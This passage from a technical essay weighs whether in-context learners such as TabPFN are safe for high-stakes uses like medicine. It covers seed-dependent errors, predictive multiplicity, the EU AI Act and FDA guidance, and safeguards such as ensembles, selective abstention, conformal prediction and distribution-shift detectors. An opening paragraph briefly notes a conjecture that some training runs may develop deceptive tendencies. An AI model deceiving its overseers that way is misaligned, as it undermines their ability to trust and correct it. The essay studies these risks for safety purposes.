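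On the second premise, UK AISI holds that runs with identical architectures can reach qualitatively different solutions, and that some memorise, others generalise, and some may develop deceptive tendencies. Experiments on label matching, Markov chains and addition support the general claim, but the part about deception is a conjecture. UK AISI also lists the influence of random starting weights on generalisation as an open question. For in-context regression, most of the evidence still comes from groups of three seeds.

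Ordinary tests can miss errors. D'Amour and colleagues argued that these tests cannot distinguish runs that differ only on unfamiliar inputs. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of UK AISI's agenda, adds that small benchmarks cannot directly measure very rare behaviour. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000.

UK AISI argues that evidence about average behaviour is not enough if an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states. An attacker can search for inputs that trigger a failure and then use them repeatedly, so the failure's rarity in ordinary use offers little protection. Buhl and colleagues accept that their own safety case, which limits the share of wrong outputs, does not work in high-stakes settings. They consider it plausible that the people who judge a system's outputs are less likely to miss severe errors than minor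 ones, in which case the remaining errors would do little harm, but they do not rely on this.

### What seed dependence adds

A model that fails on inputs nobody can identify is unsafe for high-stakes use, and it would be no safer if every other run failed on the same inputs. The conclusion therefore does not depend on differences between seeds. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) likewise point out in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* that models can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

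Seed dependence matters because it makes experience with one version of a model much weaker evidence about a retrained version. Five years of safe use would be good evidence if all runs behaved alike, but if they differ, users have to learn about the new model's failures almost from scratch.

The argument also applies beyond in-context learners. Doctors, for example, learn good practice imperfectly, differ according to where they trained, and pass exams that sample only part of what they will face. Hospitals employ them anyway, with supervision and second opinions. This is consistent with the argument, whose conclusion allows use with safeguards. But someone who refuses to use a model has to use something else, which may be worse. If a clinician makes ten serious errors in 1,000 cases and the model would make one whatever its seed, refusing the model means nine more errors.

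### The objection from the fixed model

The strongest objection to ruling out high-stakes use is that a hospital uses one model with fixed weights, not a training recipe, and can test that model directly. If the test is large and the test patients resemble the hospital's own, the hospital doesn't need to know how other runs would have behaved.

This is correct, and it defeats the simplest version of the argument. The difficulty is the size of the test. Suppose a model makes no errors on $M$ test cases, and the hospital then relies on it $N$ times in a setting where one failure is unacceptable. Let $p$ be the highest failure rate compatible with the test at 95% confidence. To keep the chance of any failure in the $N$ uses below 5%, the hospital needs

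$$(1-p)^M = 0.05, \quad (1-p)^N \ge 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad M \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\,N \approx 58N$$

A perfect score on about 58,000 cases would therefore be enough evidence for only 1,000 uses. That many cases are very easy to generate for synthetic regression, but in medicine the test would require 58,000 patients with known outcomes, and the model would have to be right about all of them. Direct testing is much more practical when some errors are acceptable.

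The calculation also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the test cases. More tests on familiar prompts would not have exposed the failure that Hill and colleagues found along the untrained directions.

Safety may be especially hard to infer from tests on familiar tasks. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate one of two teachers. One teacher only carried out the task, while the other also avoided dangerous situations or coped with disturbances. The agents included a neural network flying a simulated quadcopter and a language model working with customer records. The agents imitated the two teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but they were considerably worse at imitating the safe one on new tasks.

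Slutzky and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. For a simple control problem, they prove that in many cases the best safe controller can change faster, as the task changes, than the best controller that ignores safety. A small difference between the tested task and the real one can then require a large change in behaviour. These experiments compare teachers, not seeds, so they support only the point about unforeseen inputs.

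Models also don't stay fixed for long, because developers retrain them on new data and vendors replace them. The plan Buhl and colleagues describe involves continually retraining the agent while it is in use. Feng and colleagues found that language models can diverge even when reinforcement learning resumes from the same saved state, so a late update can also produce unexpected behaviour.

An organisation can answer this by repeating its tests on every new version. It can easily rerun stored test cases, but not a two-year clinical trial or several years of experience in use. Results from the trial and from past use apply to the new version only as far as it behaves like the old one, and nobody can tell from one run how alike they are. The objection therefore succeeds for a model whose weights stay frozen and whose users have tested it heavily on the kinds of input it will receive, but it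 is much weaker for a service whose vendor changes the model every few months.

### When a person's outcome turns on a seed

A model can be accurate enough to be safe and still give some people arbitrary answers. Two calibrated runs disagree about as often as each is wrong, so some people would get a different answer if the developer had used a different seed. This objection is about fairness, and testing the chosen model more thoroughly does not resolve it.

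*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) studies predictive multiplicity, where several models perform almost equally well but give some people conflicting predictions. Its smallest example has 100 people in four groups of 25. Each model is a straight line separating "yes" from "no", and no such line can classify more than 75 people correctly.

| Features | Right answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
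|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 0, 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 1, 0 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | no | yes | no | no | no |

All four models get 75 people right, yet any two of them disagree about 50. Marx and colleagues define two measures of such conflict. Let $h_0$ be the model in use and $S$ the set of models whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ higher. Then

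$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h \in S}\,[\,h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)\,], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}[\,h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)\,]$$

Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if a single competitor replaced the model in use. If model A is in use, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%.

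Accuracy limits discrepancy because two models can disagree on a yes/no question only where one of them is wrong. They therefore can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. If the model in use has error rate $R$, discrepancy is at most $2R + \epsilon$. The example reaches that limit, with an error rate of 25% and a discrepancy of 50%. At an error rate of 1%, switching to an equally accurate model would change at most 2% of the predictions.

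Real data can also produce large conflicts. On the COMPAS records, which concern reoffending among defendants in the United States, Marx and colleagues found a model only 1% less accurate than the best one that gave over 17% of people a different prediction. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on the choice of model. They suggest that decision-makers in such a case may want to ignore the predictions for the people affected, or not use the model at all. Those people should also have a say in the choice of model and be able to contest the result.

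These figures describe the worst case, because the method searches for the competitors that disagree most. A new seed produces whatever model training happens to reach, which may be much closer to the old one. Cooper and colleagues come nearer to ordinary retraining. They repeatedly resampled the training data, trained a model on each sample, and measured how often two of the models agreed about the same person. If $B_0$ of $B$ models answer "no" and $B_1$ answer "yes", this self-consistency is

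$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

Self-consistency equals 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. With 101 random forests trained on the COMPAS records, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means at least 19 of the models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of people, the models split almost evenly. Average error rates differed little between racial groups, so a standard fairness check of one model could have missed this inconsistency.

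On a second dataset, Old Adult, self-consistency was above 0.9 for most people, but predictions were less stable for men than for women. The instability on both datasets came from the training data, not from seeds. Reoffending is also hard to predict, which leaves more room for predictions to disagree.

Models can give very different risk estimates even when their yes/no answers match. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two models classify every case identically, but one puts the risk for a particular case at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. A doctor might treat the same patient very differently depending on which model the hospital used.

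An arbitrary decision does not clearly wrong the person it affects. People often accept a lottery as a fair way to share out something scarce, and a lender has no obvious duty to choose borrowers by the best possible method. Medicine is different because a doctor owes each patient careful judgement. If ten equally good runs split evenly on whether a patient needs surgery, a doctor who reports only one run's answer hides how weakly the data support it.

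Developers can also benefit from having several equally accurate models, because they could pick the one that does best on, for example, patients with rare conditions. Cooper and colleagues object that choosing among models only moves the arbitrariness to that choice. This is true when the models differ only by chance, but a choice made for a good reason is not arbitrary in the same way.

Giving everyone the same model does not solve the problem, because it repeats the same mistakes everywhere. Suppose ten banks each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same creditworthy applicant is one in ten billion. If they share one model, one creditworthy applicant in ten cannot borrow from any of them. The total number of wrongful refusals is the same, but with a shared model they all fall on the same applicants. Training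 a separate model for each bank would help only partly, since by Jordan's arithmetic two calibrated runs share about half their errors.

### TabPFN and clinical data

With TabPFN, the in-context learner for tables of data, a hospital could put the records of past patients into the prompt, add a new patient whose outcome is unknown, and get a prediction without training anything. The developers train TabPFN on synthetic tables to approximate Bayesian prediction, so the first premise holds by design. The version they described in *Nature* in January 2025 handles up to 10,000 rows, and TabPFN-2.5, released that November, handles up to 50,000. Researchers have tried TabPFN on clinical data.

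Everyone who downloads a given version of the model gets the same weights. The seed that users can set controls only how the software shuffles and prepares the table before averaging several predictions. If a hospital repeats its analysis with ten of these seeds and gets stable answers, it has learned nothing about how a model from another training run would behave.

Someone would have to train the model repeatedly to find out how often a training run turns out bad. Training the *Nature* version once took about two weeks on a machine with eight graphics cards. Showing that fewer than 5% of runs turn out bad would take 59 clean runs, which would need over two years on one machine or about two weeks on 59. That would be expensive but possible for a company, unlike 59 runs of a frontier language model.

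Changes to the prompt also complicate clinical validation of an in-context learner. The weights stay fixed, but the hospital changes the prompt whenever it adds or removes records. Two hospitals with the same version of TabPFN and different patients are in effect using different predictors. A study that tests one version on one hospital's stored records is good evidence about that version with those records, weaker evidence about it with another hospital's records, and still weaker evidence about the next version of the model.

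Whether inconsistency between runs matters depends on how much harm a wrong prediction can do. UK AISI contrasts a typo in a discharge note with a recommendation to give a hundred times the right dose. A hospital can tolerate many errors from TabPFN if it uses the model to decide whom to invite for a routine check, but not if it lets the model set doses without review.

### What regulators require

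Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently in both respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act defines "high-risk" by type of use, and the category includes credit scoring, hiring and many medical devices. This is broader than what Buhl and colleagues mean by high stakes, since a wrong decision on one loan is rarely catastrophic.

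Article 15 requires a single system to perform consistently over time, so a provider does not have to train the model several times and compare the results. If the provider replaces the model, the system must still meet the standard, so a bad retraining run could put the provider in breach. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to medical devices and other regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

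The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its expectations for AI-enabled medical devices in guidance, but this is not binding, so it cannot require repeated training. Its draft guidance of January 2025 covers a device's whole life, from design and testing to monitoring in use. Under separate guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can get planned changes, including retraining, authorised in advance. The manufacturer explains what it will change, how it will validate each change and what the risks are.

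Seed variance matters most to a regulator when it authorises a retrained model in advance. The model does not exist yet, so the FDA has to judge the manufacturer's procedure for training and checking it. Several runs with different seeds that all pass the same tests would be better evidence for that procedure than a single run.

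## Which safeguards answer the objection

The argument against high-stakes use does not rule out an in-context learner with adequate safeguards. A safeguard can make answers depend less on the seed, catch errors that ordinary tests miss, limit the harm from remaining errors, or replace the learner.

### Averaging several runs

An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained models, usually by averaging them. This attacks the premise that a learner's errors depend on its seed. Suppose least squares predicts 21 for some prompt, while runs of a learner predict 15 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The expected squared distance between least squares and an average of $N$ independent runs is

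$$(15-21)^2 + \frac{3^2}{N} = 36 + \frac{9}{N}$$

That gives 45 for one run and 36.9 for ten. The first term is the shared error, which stays the same however many runs are averaged. The second is the seed variance, which is divided by the number of runs because their separate deviations partly cancel.

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for agents. They took one trained agent, taught $N$ fresh networks to imitate it (a step called distillation) and averaged the networks' outputs. Under strong assumptions, including infinitely wide networks, the ensemble's shortfall in new situations is at most proportional to

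$$\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants and $\kappa$ measures how poorly the training situations cover the possible ones. More networks shrink only the second term.

This was tested on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. The networks were trained with the arm's shoulder in four positions around the target and tested with it at any angle. The average test score was 0.78 for a single network, 0.86 for an ensemble of ten and 0.98 for an ensemble of 100. A single network trained on eight positions scored 1.11, so doubling the number of training positions helped more than using 100 networks. Using ensembles also did not make the scores more consistent. The standard deviation across 20 seeds was 0.11 for single networks and 0.13 for ensembles of 100.

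In a grid world with four rooms, ten networks distilled on varied data did better in new layouts than the agent they imitated. They needed only about 12% more interaction with the environment than the agent's training took. But networks that copy one agent can inherit mistakes caused by its seed.

The closest evidence on in-context learners comes from language models. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) pooled the predictions of similar models, including several families whose members differed only in their seed. They split the models' avoidable error into a part that pooling removes and a part that remains. In one family, their fitted curves imply that a model ten times larger has 31% less of the removable error and 42% less of the remaining error. Pooling therefore removes a growing share of this avoidable error as models grow,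 though the exact share depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is.

Even so, most ensembles did worse than one larger model with the same total budget. Some did better on specialised material such as chess games and formal proofs, where their members disagreed more. All these figures are for text prediction, so they do not measure how far an ensemble would close the approximation gap in regression.

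When runs form two groups, their average may match neither. A majority vote is safer if most runs are good. Suppose each run independently has a 30% chance of being bad, and all bad runs give the same wrong answer. A vote among 11 runs is then wrong about 8% of the time. If the chance of a bad run is 60%, the vote is wrong 75% of the time, which is worse than using a single run.

Branches from one partly trained run take less compute than complete runs but form a less varied ensemble. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' fitted curve for small character-level models implies that branching halfway removes about 63% of the disagreement found between independent runs. Training only small add-on matrices (LoRA) on a late checkpoint reduced the disagreement by a further factor of two to four. Feng and colleagues' halfway branches also varied less than their complete retrainings. Branches share any errors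 that arose before the split, so closer agreement between them is not reassuring. Anchoring, which makes runs more alike during training, has the same limitation.

### Choosing the best run

A developer can instead train several runs, test them on unfamiliar prompts and keep the best. This can work where voting fails, because even if 80% of runs are bad, a set of ten includes at least one good run 89% of the time. However, selection protects only against failures that the developer's tests cover.

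The winner's score is also too high on average, because a run wins partly by being lucky on the test. Suppose the scores of ten runs have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and test noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.26. The best run will lead the average by about 4.6 points, of which about 0.8 is luck.

The bias is more serious when the test is meant to detect rare failures. Suppose ten runs each fail on 0.3% of prompts. Each run has only a 5% chance of passing 1,000 test prompts without an error, so if a run chosen in advance did so, that would be good evidence that its failure rate is below 0.3%. But there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten passes without an error, even though none is better than the others.

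The remedy is to test the selected run once on fresh prompts. If it does badly and the developer picks another run, that run needs its own fresh prompts. Selecting among runs does not reduce the number of clean test cases that a high-stakes setting requires.

### Answering only when runs agree

Several runs can also show when to withhold an answer. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) had a set of models vote and gave an answer only if the majority was statistically significant. At the 5% level, at least nine out of ten models have to agree, since an 8–2 split would be fairly common by chance if two answers were equally likely. A set of five models can never give an answer at this level, because even a unanimous vote would have a 6.25% probability by chance.

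Such an ensemble has at most a 5% chance, on any input, of giving a different answer from the one most runs would give. Black and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers, not in-context learners, on seven datasets, most of them medical or financial. On the credit, seizure and drug-dosing data, at least two of 24 single models disagreed on 6% to 57% of cases. Ensembles of ten models never contradicted one another on any dataset. They declined to answer 3% to 6% of cases on six datasets and 29% on the seventh, German Credit, which had only 800 training records.

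A selective ensemble is a good answer to the complaint that a person's outcome depends on the random seed, but it does little about errors that the runs share. In recommending doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, selective ensembles of ten answered 95% of cases and were right on about 69% of those. An ordinary vote with no abstention was right on 69% of all cases, so the selective ensembles were consistent but not noticeably more accurate.

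### Answering only familiar prompts

A model can decline prompts unlike those it was trained on, even if only one copy of it exists. This counts against the premise that nobody can identify the inputs on which it fails. Hill and colleagues' spectral signature is one check for such prompts, and *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents another for TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL.

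One method takes a batch of new cases and briefly retrains the last part of a copy of the model to contradict the original model's answers on that batch while staying correct on familiar cases with known answers. If the new cases resemble the familiar ones, these aims conflict, and the copy's error on the familiar cases stays high. If the new cases are very different, the copy can achieve both aims, so an unusually low error on the familiar cases triggers an alarm.

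The user first repeats the procedure on $K$ familiar batches to decide what counts as unusually low. If the user sets the alarm threshold at the lowest 5% of those results, the false alarm rate is at most $5\% + 1/(K+1)$, or 6% for $K = 99$. This holds if the batches are interchangeable and the user fixes all settings in advance.

Across 14 datasets, the method detected harmful changes at least as well as 15 alternatives, and it had the best balance between detecting them and raising false alarms on harmless changes. However, the main comparison used a setting tuned on data already known to be unfamiliar, so the false alarm guarantee does not cover that comparison. The proof that the method detects changes applies only to severe ones, and its condition failed on all ten benchmarks where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it. The method also tests whole batches, so it may miss one unusual patient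 among many ordinary ones.

Even a useful detector can leave too much risk. Suppose 1% of prompts are unfamiliar and half of those cause an unacceptable failure. Without a detector, at least one such failure is almost certain in 1,000 prompts. Hill and colleagues' detector misses 19% of unfamiliar prompts, so the chance of at least one failure would be 61%. It would also refer about 67 of the 1,000 prompts to a person, most of them harmless.

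### Asking for help when mistakes are irreversible

Most theory about learning by trial and error assumes that a learner can recover from any mistake. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, drop that assumption and give the learner a mentor who shows it what to do when asked. Their algorithm records the situations in which it asked because they were unfamiliar. If the mentor chose the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation, the algorithm acts alone; otherwise it asks. It also asks occasionally at random, to keep learning.

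They prove that, over a long enough period, the learner does nearly as well as the mentor on average while asking on a shrinking share of steps. Its total added risk of catastrophe, compared with following the mentor, also tends to zero. The central assumption, called local generalisation, is

$$\big|\mu(s, \pi(s)) - \mu(s, \pi(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the mentor's action in situation $s$, $\mu$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and $L$ is a constant. In words, an action the mentor chose in one situation, if reused in a similar one, is nearly as safe as what the mentor would choose there. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should also suit a 3.1 mm spot.

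The proof also requires a mentor who is always available, full information about the current situation, and a known set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. The learner must measure the distance between situations perfectly, and Hill and colleagues' detector is far from doing so.

The learner may also need to ask for help very often. Over $T$ steps, the bound on the share of steps that need help falls only as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 3% with one dimension and 53% with ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Their result shows that a learner can become both safe and self-sufficient under these conditions, but a trained transformer does not meet them just by having an option to ask for help.

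### Prediction intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a range of answers instead of one, with a guaranteed chance of including the truth. The guarantee holds even though the learner only approximates its target, which addresses the demand for assurance. Suppose there are 19 examples and one query, and every ordering of the 20 is equally likely (exchangeability). For each candidate answer, the method adds the query with that answer to the examples, has the model predict all 20 outputs, and measures the errors. It rejects the candidate if the query's error is the largest. When the candidate is the true answer, the query is no more likely than any other item to have the largest error, so the method rejects the truth at most one time in 20. The range of remaining candidates therefore includes the truth at least 95% of the time.

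With an ordinary method, this means refitting the model for every candidate. Huang, Rossi and colleagues (2025) point out in *From predictions to confidence intervals* that an in-context learner only has to read a new prompt. They applied the idea to noisy linear regression and compared the intervals from a linear-attention transformer with those from exact ridge regression on the same examples.

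If exchangeability holds, a bad training run generally produces wider intervals, not lower coverage. But this requires the model to treat all the examples alike, which Garg and colleagues' transformer does not do because each position attends only to earlier ones. Measuring errors on a separate calibration set avoids this problem.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the test distribution, as *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) states. A method with 95% coverage could be right about every patient in a group that makes up 90% of cases and about only half of the rest. If the mix of patients changes, overall coverage can fall. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this with data from 26 domains in varying proportions. Standard conformal prediction missed its coverage target in some of the mixtures. Three adapted methods met it, but the one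 designed for the worst case produced far larger prediction sets than necessary.

High-stakes settings also need coverage much higher than 95%. A finite interval with 99.9% coverage requires at least 999 examples with known answers, and would still miss the truth about once in 1,000 uses. A user can refer a case to a person when its interval is too wide for a safe decision, but that does not help when the interval is narrow and wrong.

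### Training with a safety budget

Another approach is to include harm in the training objective. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, did this for agents that learn new tasks by trial and error while their weights stay fixed. The agent's prompt contains its previous attempts, called episodes, with the reward and the safety cost of each action. It also receives the remaining safety budget as an input. Training maximises

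$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k G_k\Big] - \lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[C_k] - \delta\big)$$

where $G_k$ and $C_k$ are the total reward and cost of episode $k$, $\delta$ is the budget and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. An episode within budget incurs no penalty. Training raises $\lambda$ while the worst episode exceeds the budget, and lowers it when all are below.

In one test, the agent had to find a goal on a 9-by-9 grid with 25 obstacles, and it received a penalty of 1 each time it stepped on an obstacle. It could see only its own position. The goal and obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edge in testing. Moeini and colleagues ran a similar test with simulated robots, and another in which robots had to move at speeds not used in training.

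In every environment, rewards rose and costs fell as the agent gained experience of the new task. It did better overall than three other methods, two of which updated their weights during testing. One of the three did nearly as well on the grid but did not reduce its costs in the robot version. The agent also took more risks when given a larger budget, and nearly all its episodes stayed within the limit.

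These results in unfamiliar environments are encouraging, but the agent discovers obstacles by hitting them, which is acceptable when a collision loses one point but not when it kills someone. The constraint also limits only the expected cost, so an agent with a cost of zero in nine episodes out of ten and 50 in the tenth would satisfy a budget of 5. Moeini and colleagues prove that any policy their procedure converges to solves the constrained problem, but not that training always reaches such a policy. They recommend using human oversight and other safety measures alongside their method. Their main results average over test tasks, so they do not show how much separately trained agents would differ.

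### Running the exact method

When the target method is known and takes little compute, the simplest safeguard is to use it instead of the learner. For 20 coefficients and 40 examples, least squares takes roughly 20,000 multiplications, while Garg and colleagues' transformer takes several hundred million. Least squares has no training seed and its only approximation is rounding, so the premises about approximation and seeds no longer apply. The remaining risk is that least squares is the wrong method, for instance because the true rule is curved.

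The exact method can also be used to check a learner. A user might run both and have a person review any case where they differ by more than a set amount. Checking an answer can take less computation than finding it. If a learner proposes the coefficient 2 for the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), the user only has to confirm that $X^\top X \hat{w} = X^\top y$, which here is $10 \times 2 = 20$. Ordinary software can also check every sum from Zhou and colleagues' addition models.

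This safeguard is hardest to use where in-context learners are most useful. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that TabPFN approximates a Bayesian prediction. Computing that prediction exactly takes a lot of computation. Closer approximations, such as Gagnon and colleagues' Monte Carlo predictor, may help small models. A hospital could also compare TabPFN with a simpler method such as logistic regression, but a disagreement would not show which was wrong. For most requests to a language model, no exact method exists.

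### Costs and models trained only once

The safeguards differ greatly in cost, and several need more than one training run.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Possible with one training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging or voting | Several runs, and a prediction from each for every prompt | Only with branches or distilled copies, which share errors |
| Choosing the best run | Several runs, stress tests and fresh test data | Only among branches |
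| Answering when runs agree | At least six runs at the 5% level, and a person for other cases | Only with branches, whose agreement means less |
| Familiarity check | Familiar cases with known answers, some computing, and a person for flagged cases | Yes |
| Asking a mentor | A mentor's time, possibly on most steps | Yes, but the proof needs perfect distance measurement |
| Conformal prediction | Cases with known answers, and sometimes many predictions per query | Yes |
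| Safety budget | Training on many tasks with measurable costs | Yes, if the developer includes it from the start |
| Exact method | Often less than running the learner | Yes, where one exists |

Any safeguard that needs several runs is feasible for small regression learners, though the exact method usually takes less compute and works better. For TabPFN, a company could afford an ensemble of separately trained models, but each prediction would take several times as much compute. The developer of a frontier model has to rely mainly on safeguards that work with a single run.

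Some of these safeguards work better together. Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, and a familiarity check can test that assumption. When the check flags a case, a person can take over. But if an unfamiliar case passes the check, the user receives an interval that has no guarantee and looks the same as one that does.
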